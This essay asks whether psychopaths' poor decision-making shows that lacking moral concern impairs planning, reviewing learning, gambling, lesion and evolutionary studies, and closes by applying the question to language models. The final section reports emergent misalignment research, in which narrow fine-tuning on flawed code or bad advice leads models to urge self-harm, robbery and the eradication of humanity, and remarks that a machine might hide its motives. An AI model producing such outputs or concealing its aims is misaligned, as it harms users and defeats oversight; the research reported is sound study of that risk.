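A psychopath could do well on an IQ test and still keep making choices that lose him money or his freedom, because solving puzzles doesn't test how sensibly he acts when he wants something. Railton takes such failures as a sign that general ability suffers without moral concern. If he is right, psychopaths should do badly by their own standards, even in tasks that affect nobody else.

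### Learning from losses

The passive avoidance task mentioned earlier, which Robert Blair and colleagues published in 2004, is a computer game. One of eight numbers appears on a screen, and the player either presses the space bar or does nothing. For four of the numbers, pressing wins 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and for the other four it loses the same amounts. Each number appears ten times, in random order.

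At first the player can only guess. Suppose he presses for 47 and loses 1,400 points, then presses for 12 and wins 700. If he presses again when 47 comes back, he makes a passive avoidance error. If he doesn't press when 12 does, he makes an omission error. A player who always presses or never presses finishes with nothing. One who tries each number once and never repeats a mistake finishes with 36,909 points.

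Psychopaths made no more omission errors (failing to respond when a response would be rewarded) than other people, and they made fewer as the reward grew. But they made more passive avoidance errors (responding when a response would be punished), and a larger penalty did not reduce these, so they seemed to take account of the size of the reward but not the size of the penalty.

Joseph Newman and David Kosson found in 1986 that psychopathic prisoners made more passive avoidance errors (responding when doing so brings a penalty) than other prisoners when a task offered both rewards and penalties, but not when it involved only penalties. *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy* (Jurjako and Malatesti, 2016) cites later work that supports this finding. The difference between the two tasks suggests that psychopathic people can learn from punishment, but have more difficulty when there is also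 a reward to win.

Researchers have since used mathematical models of learning to look for smaller differences. In a typical model, a person updates what he expects from a choice after each result:

new expectation = old expectation + *α* × (result − old expectation)

The learning rate, *α*, measures how much he adjusts. If he expects to lose 10 points and loses none, he will expect to lose 7 next time with a learning rate of 0.3, or 9 with a rate of 0.1. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, fitted models of this kind to the choices of 98 students. Those with stronger psychopathic traits performed no worse than the others. But when they faced possible losses, they adjusted less to results that were better than expected, so they may have been slower to learn which choices avoided losses. The difference is subtle, and the participants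 were students, not prisoners.

### When a good choice turns bad

In reversal learning tasks, a choice that used to bring a reward starts to bring a penalty, and the participant has to switch. For example, he may learn that touching the square on a screen is correct and touching the circle is incorrect, until the computer swaps the two without warning. Jurjako and Malatesti report that psychopaths eventually adapt in such tasks, but more slowly and with more errors than non-psychopaths.

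Newman and colleagues used a card game in which the odds get steadily worse. The player starts with ten chips and can play up to 100 cards, stopping whenever he likes. A picture card or an ace wins a chip, and a number card loses one. If the chance of losing is 10 per cent for the first ten cards and rises by ten percentage points with every ten after that, he can expect to have 30 chips after 40 cards and none after all 100. Psychopaths kept playing longer than other people. But when they could see their total earnings and had to pause before each choice, they did as well as anyone else.

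That suggests psychopaths have trouble noticing information while attending to something else, rather than a general inability to learn from mistakes. Narrow attention can also help. In one task that Jurjako and Malatesti describe, people had to respond to a letter and ignore the letters around it. When a cue showed where the target letter would appear, the surrounding letters distracted psychopaths less than they distracted other people.

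But attention may not explain everything. Inti Brazil and colleagues found that psychopaths learned a reversal as well as others when nobody had told them there was anything to learn. They did worse when told to watch for changes, which is nearly the opposite of the card results. Most learning studies also offer only two options, as PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* points out, but real decisions usually involve many more.

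### Planning and self-control

Psychologists use the term "executive function" for the abilities people need to carry out a plan. One is inhibition, which means holding back the obvious response, such as reading the word "red" when the task is to name the green ink it is printed in. Another is planning, which might be tested by having someone find the fewest moves that will rearrange some coloured balls. Shifting means switching to a new rule, and working memory means holding information in mind while using it, for example to repeat a list of numbers backwards.

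*Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) pooled 50 studies with a total of 5,694 adults. The table gives differences in standard deviations, and negative figures mean worse performance. Interpersonal and affective traits correspond roughly to Factor 1, and lifestyle and antisocial traits to Factor 2.

| Ability | Psychopathy as a whole | Interpersonal and affective traits | Lifestyle and antisocial traits |
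|---|---|---|---|
| All executive functions | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| Inhibition | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Planning | −0.50 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| Shifting | −0.12 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Working memory | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.24 |

A difference of −0.50 means that the average psychopathic person plans worse than about 69 per cent of the comparison group. That would be a real handicap, but Burghart and colleagues found signs of publication bias and think the true figure is smaller. The figure for inhibition agrees with *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, in which Gillespie, Lee and colleagues pooled 17 studies of tasks where people must withhold or cancel a response. People higher in psychopathy did slightly worse.

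None of the negative figures for interpersonal and affective traits is reliably different from zero. On this evidence, someone can be cold and manipulative without planning badly. But some of the questionnaires in this group measure boldness (fearlessness and social confidence), and a bold person may be kind. Burghart and colleagues therefore separated boldness from meanness, which is closer to a lack of moral concern. Meanness was almost unrelated to overall executive function (−0.05), while disinhibition, or poor impulse control, was associated with worse executive function (−0.29). These figures do not support the passage in their discussion that groups meanness with disinhibition as a source of poor performance.

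The contrast is much weaker in studies that used the PCL-R or similar scales. For planning, the difference was −0.39 for Factor 1 and −0.52 for Factor 2, though only three studies contributed. People who score high on one factor tend to score high on the other, so part of the Factor 1 difference may be due to Factor 2. If the correlation between the factors is about 0.5, controlling for Factor 2 would leave a small Factor 1 difference of about −0.16.

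A larger study of prisoners suggests that charm and callousness relate differently to executive functioning. In *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested 811 men. Those with higher Factor 1 scores did better on verbal tasks such as listing words that begin with a given letter and explaining proverbs. The interpersonal facet, which covers charm and manipulation, accounted for this. More callous men did slightly worse on two of the tasks, though not reliably once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Men with more antisocial traits did worse at inhibition. None of the traits reliably predicted planning, and on every task the four facets and age together explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in scores.

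Callous people may still have some weaknesses of their own. *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* reports that, among 214 men, those who were more callous or more antisocial used less efficient strategies in a test of spatial memory. Those with stronger lifestyle traits, such as impulsiveness and irresponsibility, spent less time thinking before they began a planning task, as one would expect.

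### Gambling

The tests in Burghart's review deliberately left out rewards and penalties, which gambling tasks include. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks without knowing what is in them. Ten cards from either of two decks win $1,000 but lose $1,250, while ten from either of the other two win $500 and lose $250, so the decks with smaller wins are better. Some studies found that psychopaths kept choosing the worse decks, and others found no difference between psychopaths and non-psychopaths. In one study, researchers told all the prisoners that some decks might be better than others, and the more psychopathic prisoners chose better.

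Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, gave 60 men in a Chinese prison the Iowa task and a dice game in which the odds were clear. Before each throw of the die, the man bet on one, two, three or four numbers. A bet on one number could win 1,000 points, and a bet on four could win only 100. In the standard version, a losing bet loses as many points as a winning bet would gain, so betting on one number loses about 667 points on average and betting on four gains about 33.

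Only antisocial traits predicted riskier bets (a correlation of −0.35 with the score for safe choices), which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation. Egocentricity, callousness and intelligence did not reliably predict betting. None of the traits predicted performance in the Iowa task, but the men as a group chose more bad cards than good ones and had barely begun to improve by the end, so the task could not have shown much about who learned best. Yao and colleagues also measured psychopathy with a questionnaire, and prisoners may not describe their own callousness accurately.

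### Games against other people

In games between two people, unlike in card tasks, a player may gain by exploiting the other. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money would accept two dollars out of ten, but many people refuse because they find the offer insulting.

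*The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* describes conflicting results on how psychopathic people respond to unfair offers of money. Osumi and Ohira found that people with strong psychopathic tendencies accepted such offers more often than others, and so made money. Koenigs and colleagues found that primary psychopaths, the emotionally cold kind, were especially ready to refuse in order to punish the other player. These men gave up money by refusing, so a lack of guilt evidently doesn't prevent people from acting out of spite.

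Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008), in *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*, found that male criminal psychopaths from high-security psychiatric hospitals cooperated less than healthy adults in the game and earned more. This success may not carry over to ordinary life, where other people can warn their friends or leave.

Some people with psychopathic traits seem to consider whether they will deal with someone again before cheating them. PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021) describes an experiment in which students talked to each other before playing a single round of a game. Those high in primary psychopathy tended to cheat partners who had interrupted them more often and who shared little with them, such as a hobby or a hall of residence. They had less reason to expect future dealings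 with these partners. Cheating would have won points against anyone, so sparing the more useful partners looks like foresight.

Impulsiveness, by contrast, is linked to less stable cooperation. Testori, Kempf and colleagues, in *When Do Psychopathic Traits Affect Cooperative Behavior?*, had 314 people play a repeated cooperation game online. More disinhibited players were less likely to keep cooperation going from one round to the next, although they cooperated about as much overall. Ending a profitable partnership and then having to rebuild it is a poor strategy even for someone entirely selfish.

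### What the players knew and wanted

Heidi Maibom treats the learning tasks as evidence that psychopaths are irrational. She relies on the principle that anyone who wants an end should also intend the necessary means within their power. A psychopath wants to win the game, but he keeps responding to numbers he must avoid in order to win.

Jurjako and Malatesti reply that a person can use only the means she knows about. They borrow an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone orders a gin and tonic and unknowingly drinks petrol. Her choice is terrible but not irrational. Similarly, a colour-blind player would do badly in a game that depended on telling red from green, but nobody would call her irrational. The two leading explanations of psychopaths' errors, one based on attention and the other on emotion, both suggest that psychopaths fail to take in the relevant information,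 rather than taking it in and failing to act on it.

Maibom could answer that psychopaths must have access to the information, since they do well when the task displays it clearly. Jurjako and Malatesti say that displaying it clearly changes the task. Success on the changed task doesn't show that psychopaths can access the information in the original one.

They suggest asking players to say aloud what they think is happening. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain have said "they've switched!" when the rewards changed, then kept making the wrong choice. If psychopaths did the same, the charge of irrationality would be much stronger. In Brazil's experiments, psychopaths seemed less aware of their errors than other people, which favours the charitable interpretation.

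Even if the charitable interpretation is right and psychopaths decide rationally on the information they notice, they are still less competent, because someone who often fails to notice that his plan has stopped working will get less of what he wants. The comparison with AI depends on whether an agent gets what it wants, not only on whether it decides rationally. Missing information also can't explain the dice game, where every player could see that a single number out of six was unlikely to come up.

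In a comment on the LessWrong post about psychopathy and AI, Byrnes raised the objection mentioned earlier, that the players may have cared more about fun than about points. Byrnes also suspects that psychologists could design other games in which a weak dislike of losing would help psychopaths beat everyone else.

The card game shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the fun of turning over a card is worth half a chip to a bored prisoner. He should keep playing until he expects to lose more than half a chip per card, which happens after 70 cards. He will leave with about 24 chips instead of 30, and an experimenter who counted only chips would record poor judgement even though the prisoner did what he wanted.

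Differences in what psychopaths want explain some results better than others. The psychopaths in Blair's experiment pressed more reliably for larger rewards, so they were not indifferent to points. Yet they ignored the size of the losses, even though losing 2,000 points cancels out winning 2,000. Perhaps they enjoyed winning and didn't mind losing, in which case their choices suited them. Testing that explanation requires independent evidence of what they wanted, because any mistake can be excused by supposing that the person wanted the result. The obvious source is what people say they want.

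### Plans that psychopaths make and abandon

Many psychopaths spoil their own stated plans. Wonderly describes Jeanette Kennett's argument that they are, at best, rational in the short term. A man might decide in the morning to become a professional athlete and by evening to become a doctor, without training for either. Robert Hare described a psychopath who decided to buy beer on his way to a party, then realised he had left his wallet at home. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant.

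Neither defence works well for this man. He knew where his wallet was, so he had the information he needed, and a few minutes' walk to fetch it would have got him the beer and the party he wanted. If he cared nothing about the following week, let alone a prison sentence, the robbery would be consistent with his wants, but he would be useless as a model of a capable agent, because difficult goals take longer than an evening to achieve.

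Kennett and Steve Matthews go further, arguing that the capacities people need to hold their lives together over time also make them responsive to moral claims, so rational amoral agents probably don't exist. This would be Railton's root connection in another form. But the robber's case shows only that he had little concern for others or for his own future, not that the two kinds of concern are the same capacity. Many people ruin their lives through drink or gambling while caring deeply about their children.

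The way psychologists identify psychopaths may also exaggerate the connection between the two failings. Since the PCL-R counts Factor 2 traits, people who score 30 are likely to manage their lives badly. Laboratory results are less affected by this, and they show smaller differences between psychopaths and other people. *Social decision-making in highly psychopathic offenders*, a review of 16 studies, notes that highly psychopathic people often make much the same judgements as others in experiments, despite how they treat people outside the laboratory.

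### Callousness and impulsiveness

Poor inhibition, risky betting when the odds are known, and lapses in cooperation are associated mainly with impulsive and antisocial traits. Weak planning probably is too, although studies using the PCL-R do not rule out a small contribution from Factor 1. These are the failings most likely to ruin a long project, and a person can apparently be callous yet have few of them.

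It is less clear which psychopathic traits passive avoidance errors go with, because the classic studies compared people by their total scores. There is some evidence against the possibility that a general insensitivity to bad outcomes makes callous people both cruel and careless. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong describes experiments in which prisoners saw words such as "murder". Men low in psychopathy had an automatic negative reaction within a second. Men high in psychopathy had little or none, though they reacted normally to unpleasant things that had nothing to do with morality. This suggests that someone can be unmoved by wrongdoing and still dislike the things that are bad for him, although a split-second reaction to a word is very different from a motive.

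## Why amorality and imprudence go together in humans

Many psychopaths in prison are reckless as well as callous, although the two traits are only weakly correlated in laboratory tests. Railton and Kennett think that people without moral concern also lack something they need to run their own lives. If they are right, an amoral machine should be a poor planner too. But two traits can also go together because both depend on something else. For example, schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more lessons.

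In humans, amorality and imprudence may both stem from how the brain attaches value to outcomes and makes threats feel threatening. A man who barely feels the prospect of pain may drift into debt or prison. If the thought of other people's pain affects him just as little, he may hurt them too. Nerantzi cites evidence that psychopathic people tolerate pain unusually well, and that this tolerance goes with indifference to the pain of others. Narrow attention could also contribute to both traits. Maibom has suggested that someone fixed on a goal may lose sight of other people's welfare, and he could also overlook risks to himself, such as a nearby police car.

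### Two models of one correlation

A small model makes the difference between these explanations precise. Let *M* be a person's moral concern, *P* their prudence, and *S* the strength of the brain system that both depend on, each measured in standard deviations from the average.

*M* = 0.6*S* + *u*

*P* = 0.6*S* + *v*

Here *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects each trait, and they are unrelated to *S* and to each other. Someone one standard deviation above average on *S* will typically be 0.6 standard deviations above average on both traits. The correlation between moral concern and prudence is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and it comes entirely from *S*. Among people with the same *S*, moral concern and prudence are unrelated. An agent built without *S* need not show the correlation.

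Now suppose that moral concern itself makes planning work better:

*P* = 0.36*M* + *w*

The correlation is again 0.36, so no survey of kindness and prudence could distinguish the two models. Their predictions differ when moral concern changes and *S* does not. If moral concern falls by two standard deviations, prudence stays the same in the shared-cause model but falls by 0.72 standard deviations in the direct model, which would move an average person to about the 24th percentile of prudence.

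The figure of 0.36 is only an illustration. Burghart and colleagues found almost no relation between meanness and executive function, so the real link may be much weaker.

### Brain damage in adults

Some brain injuries come fairly close to an experiment that removes a person's moral concern to see what happens to his planning. The most relevant ones affect the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, review the case of a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot. He had been careful and reliable until he was 35, when an operation for a brain tumour damaged this region on both sides. He then lost his job because he was so disorganised, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced, took up briefly with a disreputable partner and moved in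 with his parents. Yet he did at least as well as other people on nearly every standard test of intelligence, attention and executive function.

Elliot had also become emotionally numb, and Nerantzi says trivial decisions could paralyse him. Damasio thought Elliot could no longer give different values to different options, which left his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". Other patients with similar damage struggle to make a workable savings plan. When researchers ask them to imagine future events, they choose ones closer to the present than other people do. They also lose interest more quickly in rewards they have to wait for.

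The damage also affects how they treat other people. In money games, they share less with strangers and return less of the money strangers entrust to them. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* lists egocentricity and a lack of empathy among the main effects of such injuries. But people injured as adults can still explain moral rules, rarely steal or attack anyone, and mostly harm themselves.

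Elliot's case is strong evidence against the view that a person without feelings would plan like a chess computer. It gives Railton less support, because Elliot's planning collapsed while much of his morality survived. In the direct model, a person loses moral concern first, and that loss causes the bad planning.

Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, tested 28 adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 21 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people. The players had to learn which of two symbols won points more often (75 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for the other). The points were worth money to the player in some rounds, to a stranger in others, and to no one in the rest.

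Both comparison groups chose better when playing for themselves than when playing for nobody, but the 28 patients did not. When the patients played for the stranger, they chose the better symbol only 57 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing and was worse than when they played for nobody. The damage therefore seems to have weakened the effect of other people's rewards on the patients' choices and, to some extent, the effect of their own. In a related experiment, reported in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues let 25 patients choose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards. The patients were less willing than other participants to work for somebody else.

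These results fit the shared-cause model, but the apparently single system may be several neighbouring ones that a single injury tends to damage together. Gueguen and colleagues linked the difficulty in learning on a stranger's behalf to two particular areas within or next to the damaged region. If the systems are separate, even a human brain could in principle lose one and keep the others, and an engineer would be freer still to build one without the others.

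### Damage in childhood

The same damage seems to harm a person's morals more when it happens early in life. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two patients whom Steven Anderson, Damasio and others studied in 1999. One was a woman of 20 who had been hit by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. She appeared to recover within days, but at three she hardly reacted to punishment. She grew up to steal from her family, lie constantly and treat her baby with dangerous insensitivity. She could not keep a job and made no plans. The other was a man of 23 who had lost part of his right frontal lobe in a tumour operation at three months. He ran up large debts, committed clumsy thefts and did nothing for his child.

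Neither patient showed any guilt. Both had normal intelligence and came from stable homes, where their brothers and sisters turned out well. Unlike Elliot, they also reasoned badly about moral problems. They thought mainly about how to avoid punishment, as a child of about ten might.

In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared early and late injuries more directly. According to Ulu (2014), in *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*, they compared eight people who had suffered the damage by the age of 16, six who had suffered it as adults, nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 healthy people. Each person said whether they would do various things in imaginary situations. The first group was more likely than any other to accept selfish wrongs, such as harming an annoying boss. People injured as adults and healthy people rarely accepted them. Taber-Thomas and colleagues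 also reanalysed answers from psychopathic criminals, who were more willing than other criminals to accept such acts.

There were only eight patients, but their answers also varied with age at injury as one would expect. Those injured before the age of five accepted the most selfish acts, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014). They also approved of most actions that would help others at little cost, such as lying to save people from harm. They seem to have given some weight to other people's welfare, but not enough when it conflicted with what they wanted.

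A plausible explanation is that children learn moral concern partly from how it feels when things go wrong. A girl who grabs a toy faces a crying playmate and a cross parent. If neither bothers her, she has little reason to behave differently next time. Elliot had learned such lessons before he lost much of this feeling. On this account, a child needs a working sense of good and bad outcomes to become either moral or prudent. It does not follow that she has to become moral in order to be prudent, which Railton's argument requires.

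*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* also cites evidence that brain damage earlier in life causes milder cognitive problems but worse social and moral ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that moral and general learning have a single basis, although the usual cognitive tests do not detect much of what went wrong in Elliot's life.

None of these patients closely resembles a successful psychopath. The two from 1999 were impulsively aggressive, and their lies were very easy to see through. To distinguish the two models cleanly, researchers would need a patient whose injury had destroyed moral concern without directly affecting anything else. Without one, the direct model remains possible.

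### Callous children and unreliable brain scans

Most psychopaths have no obvious brain injury, so the shared cause would have to arise some other way. Psychologists look for its beginnings in children with callous-unemotional traits, meaning little guilt, little concern for others and shallow emotion. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues studied British twins aged seven. They estimated that genes accounted for about 80 per cent of what set antisocial children with these traits apart from other children, but only about 30 per cent for antisocial children without them. Children can therefore behave badly for different reasons, and many who do are not callous.

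The same year, David Hawes and Mark Dadds reported on a programme that trained parents to manage their sons' behaviour. Boys with callous-unemotional traits responded less well than other boys to time-outs, but about as well to rewards. Their weaker response to time-outs resembles the trouble that adult psychopaths have in learning to avoid losses. It also suggests how amorality and imprudence could develop together, since a boy who doesn't mind being sent to his room learns less from it about other people's feelings and about his own interests.

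The best-known theory traces both amorality and imprudence to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that helps people learn what to fear. A child with an underactive amygdala might be little troubled by a threat or by another child's frightened face. That would be the kind of shared cause the model describes, but the evidence from brain scans is poor. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of brain activity during various tasks, found no sign that amygdala activity is reduced in psychopathy and, if anything, found that it is higher.

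Studies of brain structure are no more convincing. According to Nautilus' *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, no reliable evidence links psychopathy to brain abnormalities of any kind, but some reviewers still write as though there were little doubt about the link. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* examined whether exploratory studies of unlikely brain regions explained the many null results across the whole brain. Without those studies, 460 findings were still null, or about 67 per cent of the total.

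Research on younger people has not supported the theory either. Nelson Aguiar, Vitacco and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits in adolescence*, say that researchers have reported many brain differences but that the findings are inconsistent. Ventura (2022), in *Comparação estrutural e funcional da amígdala em agressores juvenis*, found only two studies that compared the amygdala in young offenders with and without psychopathic traits, and neither detected a difference.

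The evidence on the region that Elliot lost has the same problem. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed 101 studies of adults, which had made 1,573 tests of that region and two others nearby. They report that 85.4 per cent of the tests found no significant effect. That leaves about 230 positive results, when chance alone should produce about 79, so some of the effects may be real. But the positive results were scattered widely, and researchers who can analyse their data in many ways will get extra false positives. On the other hand, small studies often miss real differences, and scattered findings could belong to one connected network.

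Brain injuries show that one kind of damage can harm both prudence and moral concern, but they don't show that psychopaths have the same damage. The *S* in the model may be real even if no one yet knows where in a psychopath's brain to look for it.

### Moral concern without typical empathy

Kennett compares psychopaths with autistic people to argue that moral concern doesn't depend on empathy. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, but they often care a great deal about honesty and fairness. An autistic woman might fail to notice that a friend is upset, yet feel bound to help as soon as somebody tells her. She might also keep a promise that most people would find too inconvenient to keep. Kennett thinks such people are moved by a concern to do what they have reason to do, which is close to Kant's picture of morality. She thinks psychopaths lack this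 concern.

Critics reply that autistic people often have difficulty working out what someone feels but may still mind that she suffers, whereas psychopaths can often tell what she feels but don't mind. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children distinguished moral rules from conventions, even those who had trouble understanding other people's beliefs. Perhaps their moral concern grows out of ordinary sympathy. Kennett's comparison is therefore good evidence that moral concern can develop without typical empathy, but weaker evidence that it can develop without any feeling for others.

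Autism also bears on the link between amorality and poor planning. Many autistic people have difficulty organising tasks or switching between them, and this does not make them callous, so people can evidently plan poorly and still have moral concern. More importantly for machines, people seem to develop moral concern in more than one way, so an agent without the usual human mechanisms would not have to be amoral. In the model, a machine that lacks *S* could have a high *M* if its builders supplied *u* in some other way.

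### Cheats or accidents

Callousness and recklessness may go together in humans for evolutionary reasons. In 1995, Linda Mealey proposed that primary psychopaths inherit a fixed strategy of cheating, which works only while few others use it. When cheats are rare, they mostly meet trusting people, but as their numbers grow, everyone becomes more wary.

Suppose cheats have 4 per cent more children than honest people when cheats are very rare, and lose two percentage points of this advantage for every 1 per cent of the population that cheats. Their share of the population would settle at 2 per cent. Above that, they would have fewer children than honest people, and their share would fall. Mealey thought that other people turned to cheating mainly because of hard circumstances.

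On this theory, impulsiveness might even be useful, because a cheat living among people who remember being cheated may do best to take what he can and move on.

The rival view is that psychopathy is an extreme or harmful variation that was never an advantage. Byrnes thinks that selection keeps human personalities varied, and that a child occasionally ends up with a combination of traits so extreme that it only harms him. He doubts Mealey's theory because people who live and work together for years learn each other's characters, however trusting they are. He adds that psychopathy is roughly as common as schizophrenia and profound autism, which were probably not advantages for hunter-gatherers.

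His point about long acquaintance is good, though a cheat could have moved between groups. The comparison with schizophrenia is weaker, because two conditions can be equally common for different reasons.

There is some evidence for Mealey's theory. If psychopathy came from something going wrong in early development, psychopaths should show other signs of it. But in 2001 Martin Lalumière, Grant Harris and Marnie Rice found that psychopathic violent offenders had suffered fewer problems around birth than other violent offenders. The other offenders may have had an unusually bad start, though, so psychopaths might look healthy only by comparison. The evidence that psychopathy is a matter of degree fits Byrnes's view more naturally, since it suggests that psychopaths are at the far end of a range rather than a separate type of person. This is not decisive, because selection can also act on traits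 that vary by degree. Testing Mealey's central claim would require checking whether cheats have more children where cheats are rarer. Byrnes says he has seen no good evidence for the theory.

Neither account gives much reason to expect the same link in a machine. If Mealey is right, selection favored callousness and impulsiveness together because the combination helped people reproduce in small human groups. That would also mean amoral people did well enough for their traits to persist, which gives little reason to think amorality severely impairs an agent. If Byrnes is right, callousness and impulsiveness occur together in some people because several human traits happen to be extreme at once.

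### Low arousal

Byrnes has a simpler explanation for why psychopaths are reckless. He thinks their bodies are chronically under-aroused, which makes them bored and eager for thrills. He says this is a fact about how psychopathy happens to arise in human brains, and that we should draw no larger lesson from it.

Some evidence fits this explanation. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jill Portnoy and David Farrington found that antisocial people had slightly lower resting heart rates than others, though it covered antisocial behaviour in general, not just psychopathy. Boredom might also explain why the prisoners kept turning over cards after losing had become more likely than winning.

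Low arousal doesn't explain why those prisoners played well once they had to pause before each choice, since a wait should make a bored man more restless. It also doesn't easily explain the two patients from 1999, whose skin responded normally to a sudden loud noise, so their bodies could be aroused. But healthy people start to sweat slightly before a risky choice in the Iowa Gambling Task, and these two did not. They seem to have been reckless because they failed to feel a bad result coming. Low arousal may be one cause of recklessness in psychopaths, but it is probably not the only one.

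Byrnes also concludes too quickly that nothing general follows. Any agent that plans must take possible losses into account when it chooses. A machine that predicted disasters accurately but gave them no weight would manage its affairs as badly as Elliot did. But these losses need not include other people's, so Byrnes can accept this point and still expect a ruthless machine to plan well.

### Social motives for poor planners

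Byrnes also proposes a reason why most people are not psychopaths. A perfect planner who wanted allies for a raid would be friendly only when that helped. Humans plan less well, especially when they are young, so evolution made them want to fit in and be liked for its own sake, through what Byrnes calls Approval Reward. He compares this to pain. People who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries, even when they know they will suffer for it later.

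Suppose a man has 100 chances to help his neighbours. On 80 of them, helping will eventually bring him 5 points of goodwill, and on the other 20 it will leave him 5 points worse off. If he simply likes helping, he helps every time and ends up with 300 points. A perfect planner helps only on the 80 good occasions and gets 400. But a planner who overlooks half of those occasions, because he is tired or tempted by something else, gets only 200. The planner has to recognise more than three-quarters of the good occasions to do better than the man who likes helping.

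This account makes the direct model partly true of humans. A psychopath with ordinary human foresight would have to reason his way to choices that other people make without thinking, and he would often get them wrong. He might lose friends and jobs as a result, even if nothing else were wrong with him. Moral concern would then be part of what makes human planning work, but only because human planning is so limited. An agent with much better foresight could plan well without moral concern.

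Children behave roughly as the account predicts. The toddlers Railton describes help strangers without a reward, long before they could work out that a reputation for helpfulness will be useful. This is fairly weak support for the account, because toddlers would also behave this way if helpfulness had evolved for another reason, such as making parents' work easier.

The account is weaker if people can read each other's motives, because they may prefer a friend who never calculates to one who has calculated correctly so far. If their distrust lost the perfect planner more than a quarter of his 400 points, he would do worse than the man who likes helping, and better foresight alone would not make up the difference. He would have to hide his motives, which is difficult for a man who lives among the same few dozen people all his life but might be easier for a machine.

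## Whether AI systems lose ability when moral concern is trained away

No known patient has lost moral concern and nothing else, so researchers cannot tell from brain injuries whether that loss alone makes people plan badly. They can run a cleaner experiment with language models by training a capable model on examples of bad conduct and checking whether it gets worse at arithmetic. If Railton's root connection holds for such systems, the model should get much worse.

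Any further training can disturb a model, though. One that gets extra training on recipes may do slightly worse at arithmetic for reasons that have nothing to do with morals. Researchers therefore need a second copy that gets equally long training on harmless examples, ideally good answers to the same questions. The cost of the bad conduct is then

(change in test scores after bad training) − (change after neutral training).

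A large negative number would support Railton, and a number near zero would count against him.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad conduct that appears in a language model after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

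*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not show it. When the model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the bad examples were not merely undoing that training.

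Most answers from such models are still harmless. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, on 168 questions about other subjects. Each model answered every question eight times, and they gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also mention work by Edward Turner and others in which a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, although 99 per cent of its answers were coherent.

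### Test scores after bad training

Domingues and colleagues made almost exactly the comparison needed to test Railton's claim. They trained eight models on each of 13 bad datasets, and trained further copies on harmless counterparts, nearly all of which used the same questions. They then tested science knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow detailed instructions. The models trained on bad data lost 1.36 percentage points on average and the neutral copies gained 0.14, so the bad conduct in the training data lowered scores by about 1.5 points.

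The table gives the average results for each model after bad training. The misconduct score combines eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, abuse and discrimination. A score of 0 means no change from the original model, and 1 means the worst possible conduct.

| Model | Rise in misconduct | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
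| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

If Railton is right, the models whose conduct worsened most should also have lost the most ability. Ministral fits this prediction, but three other models behaved noticeably worse and scored slightly better. The correlation across all eight models is about −0.66, but only about −0.24 without Ministral. With so few models, either figure could easily be due to chance.

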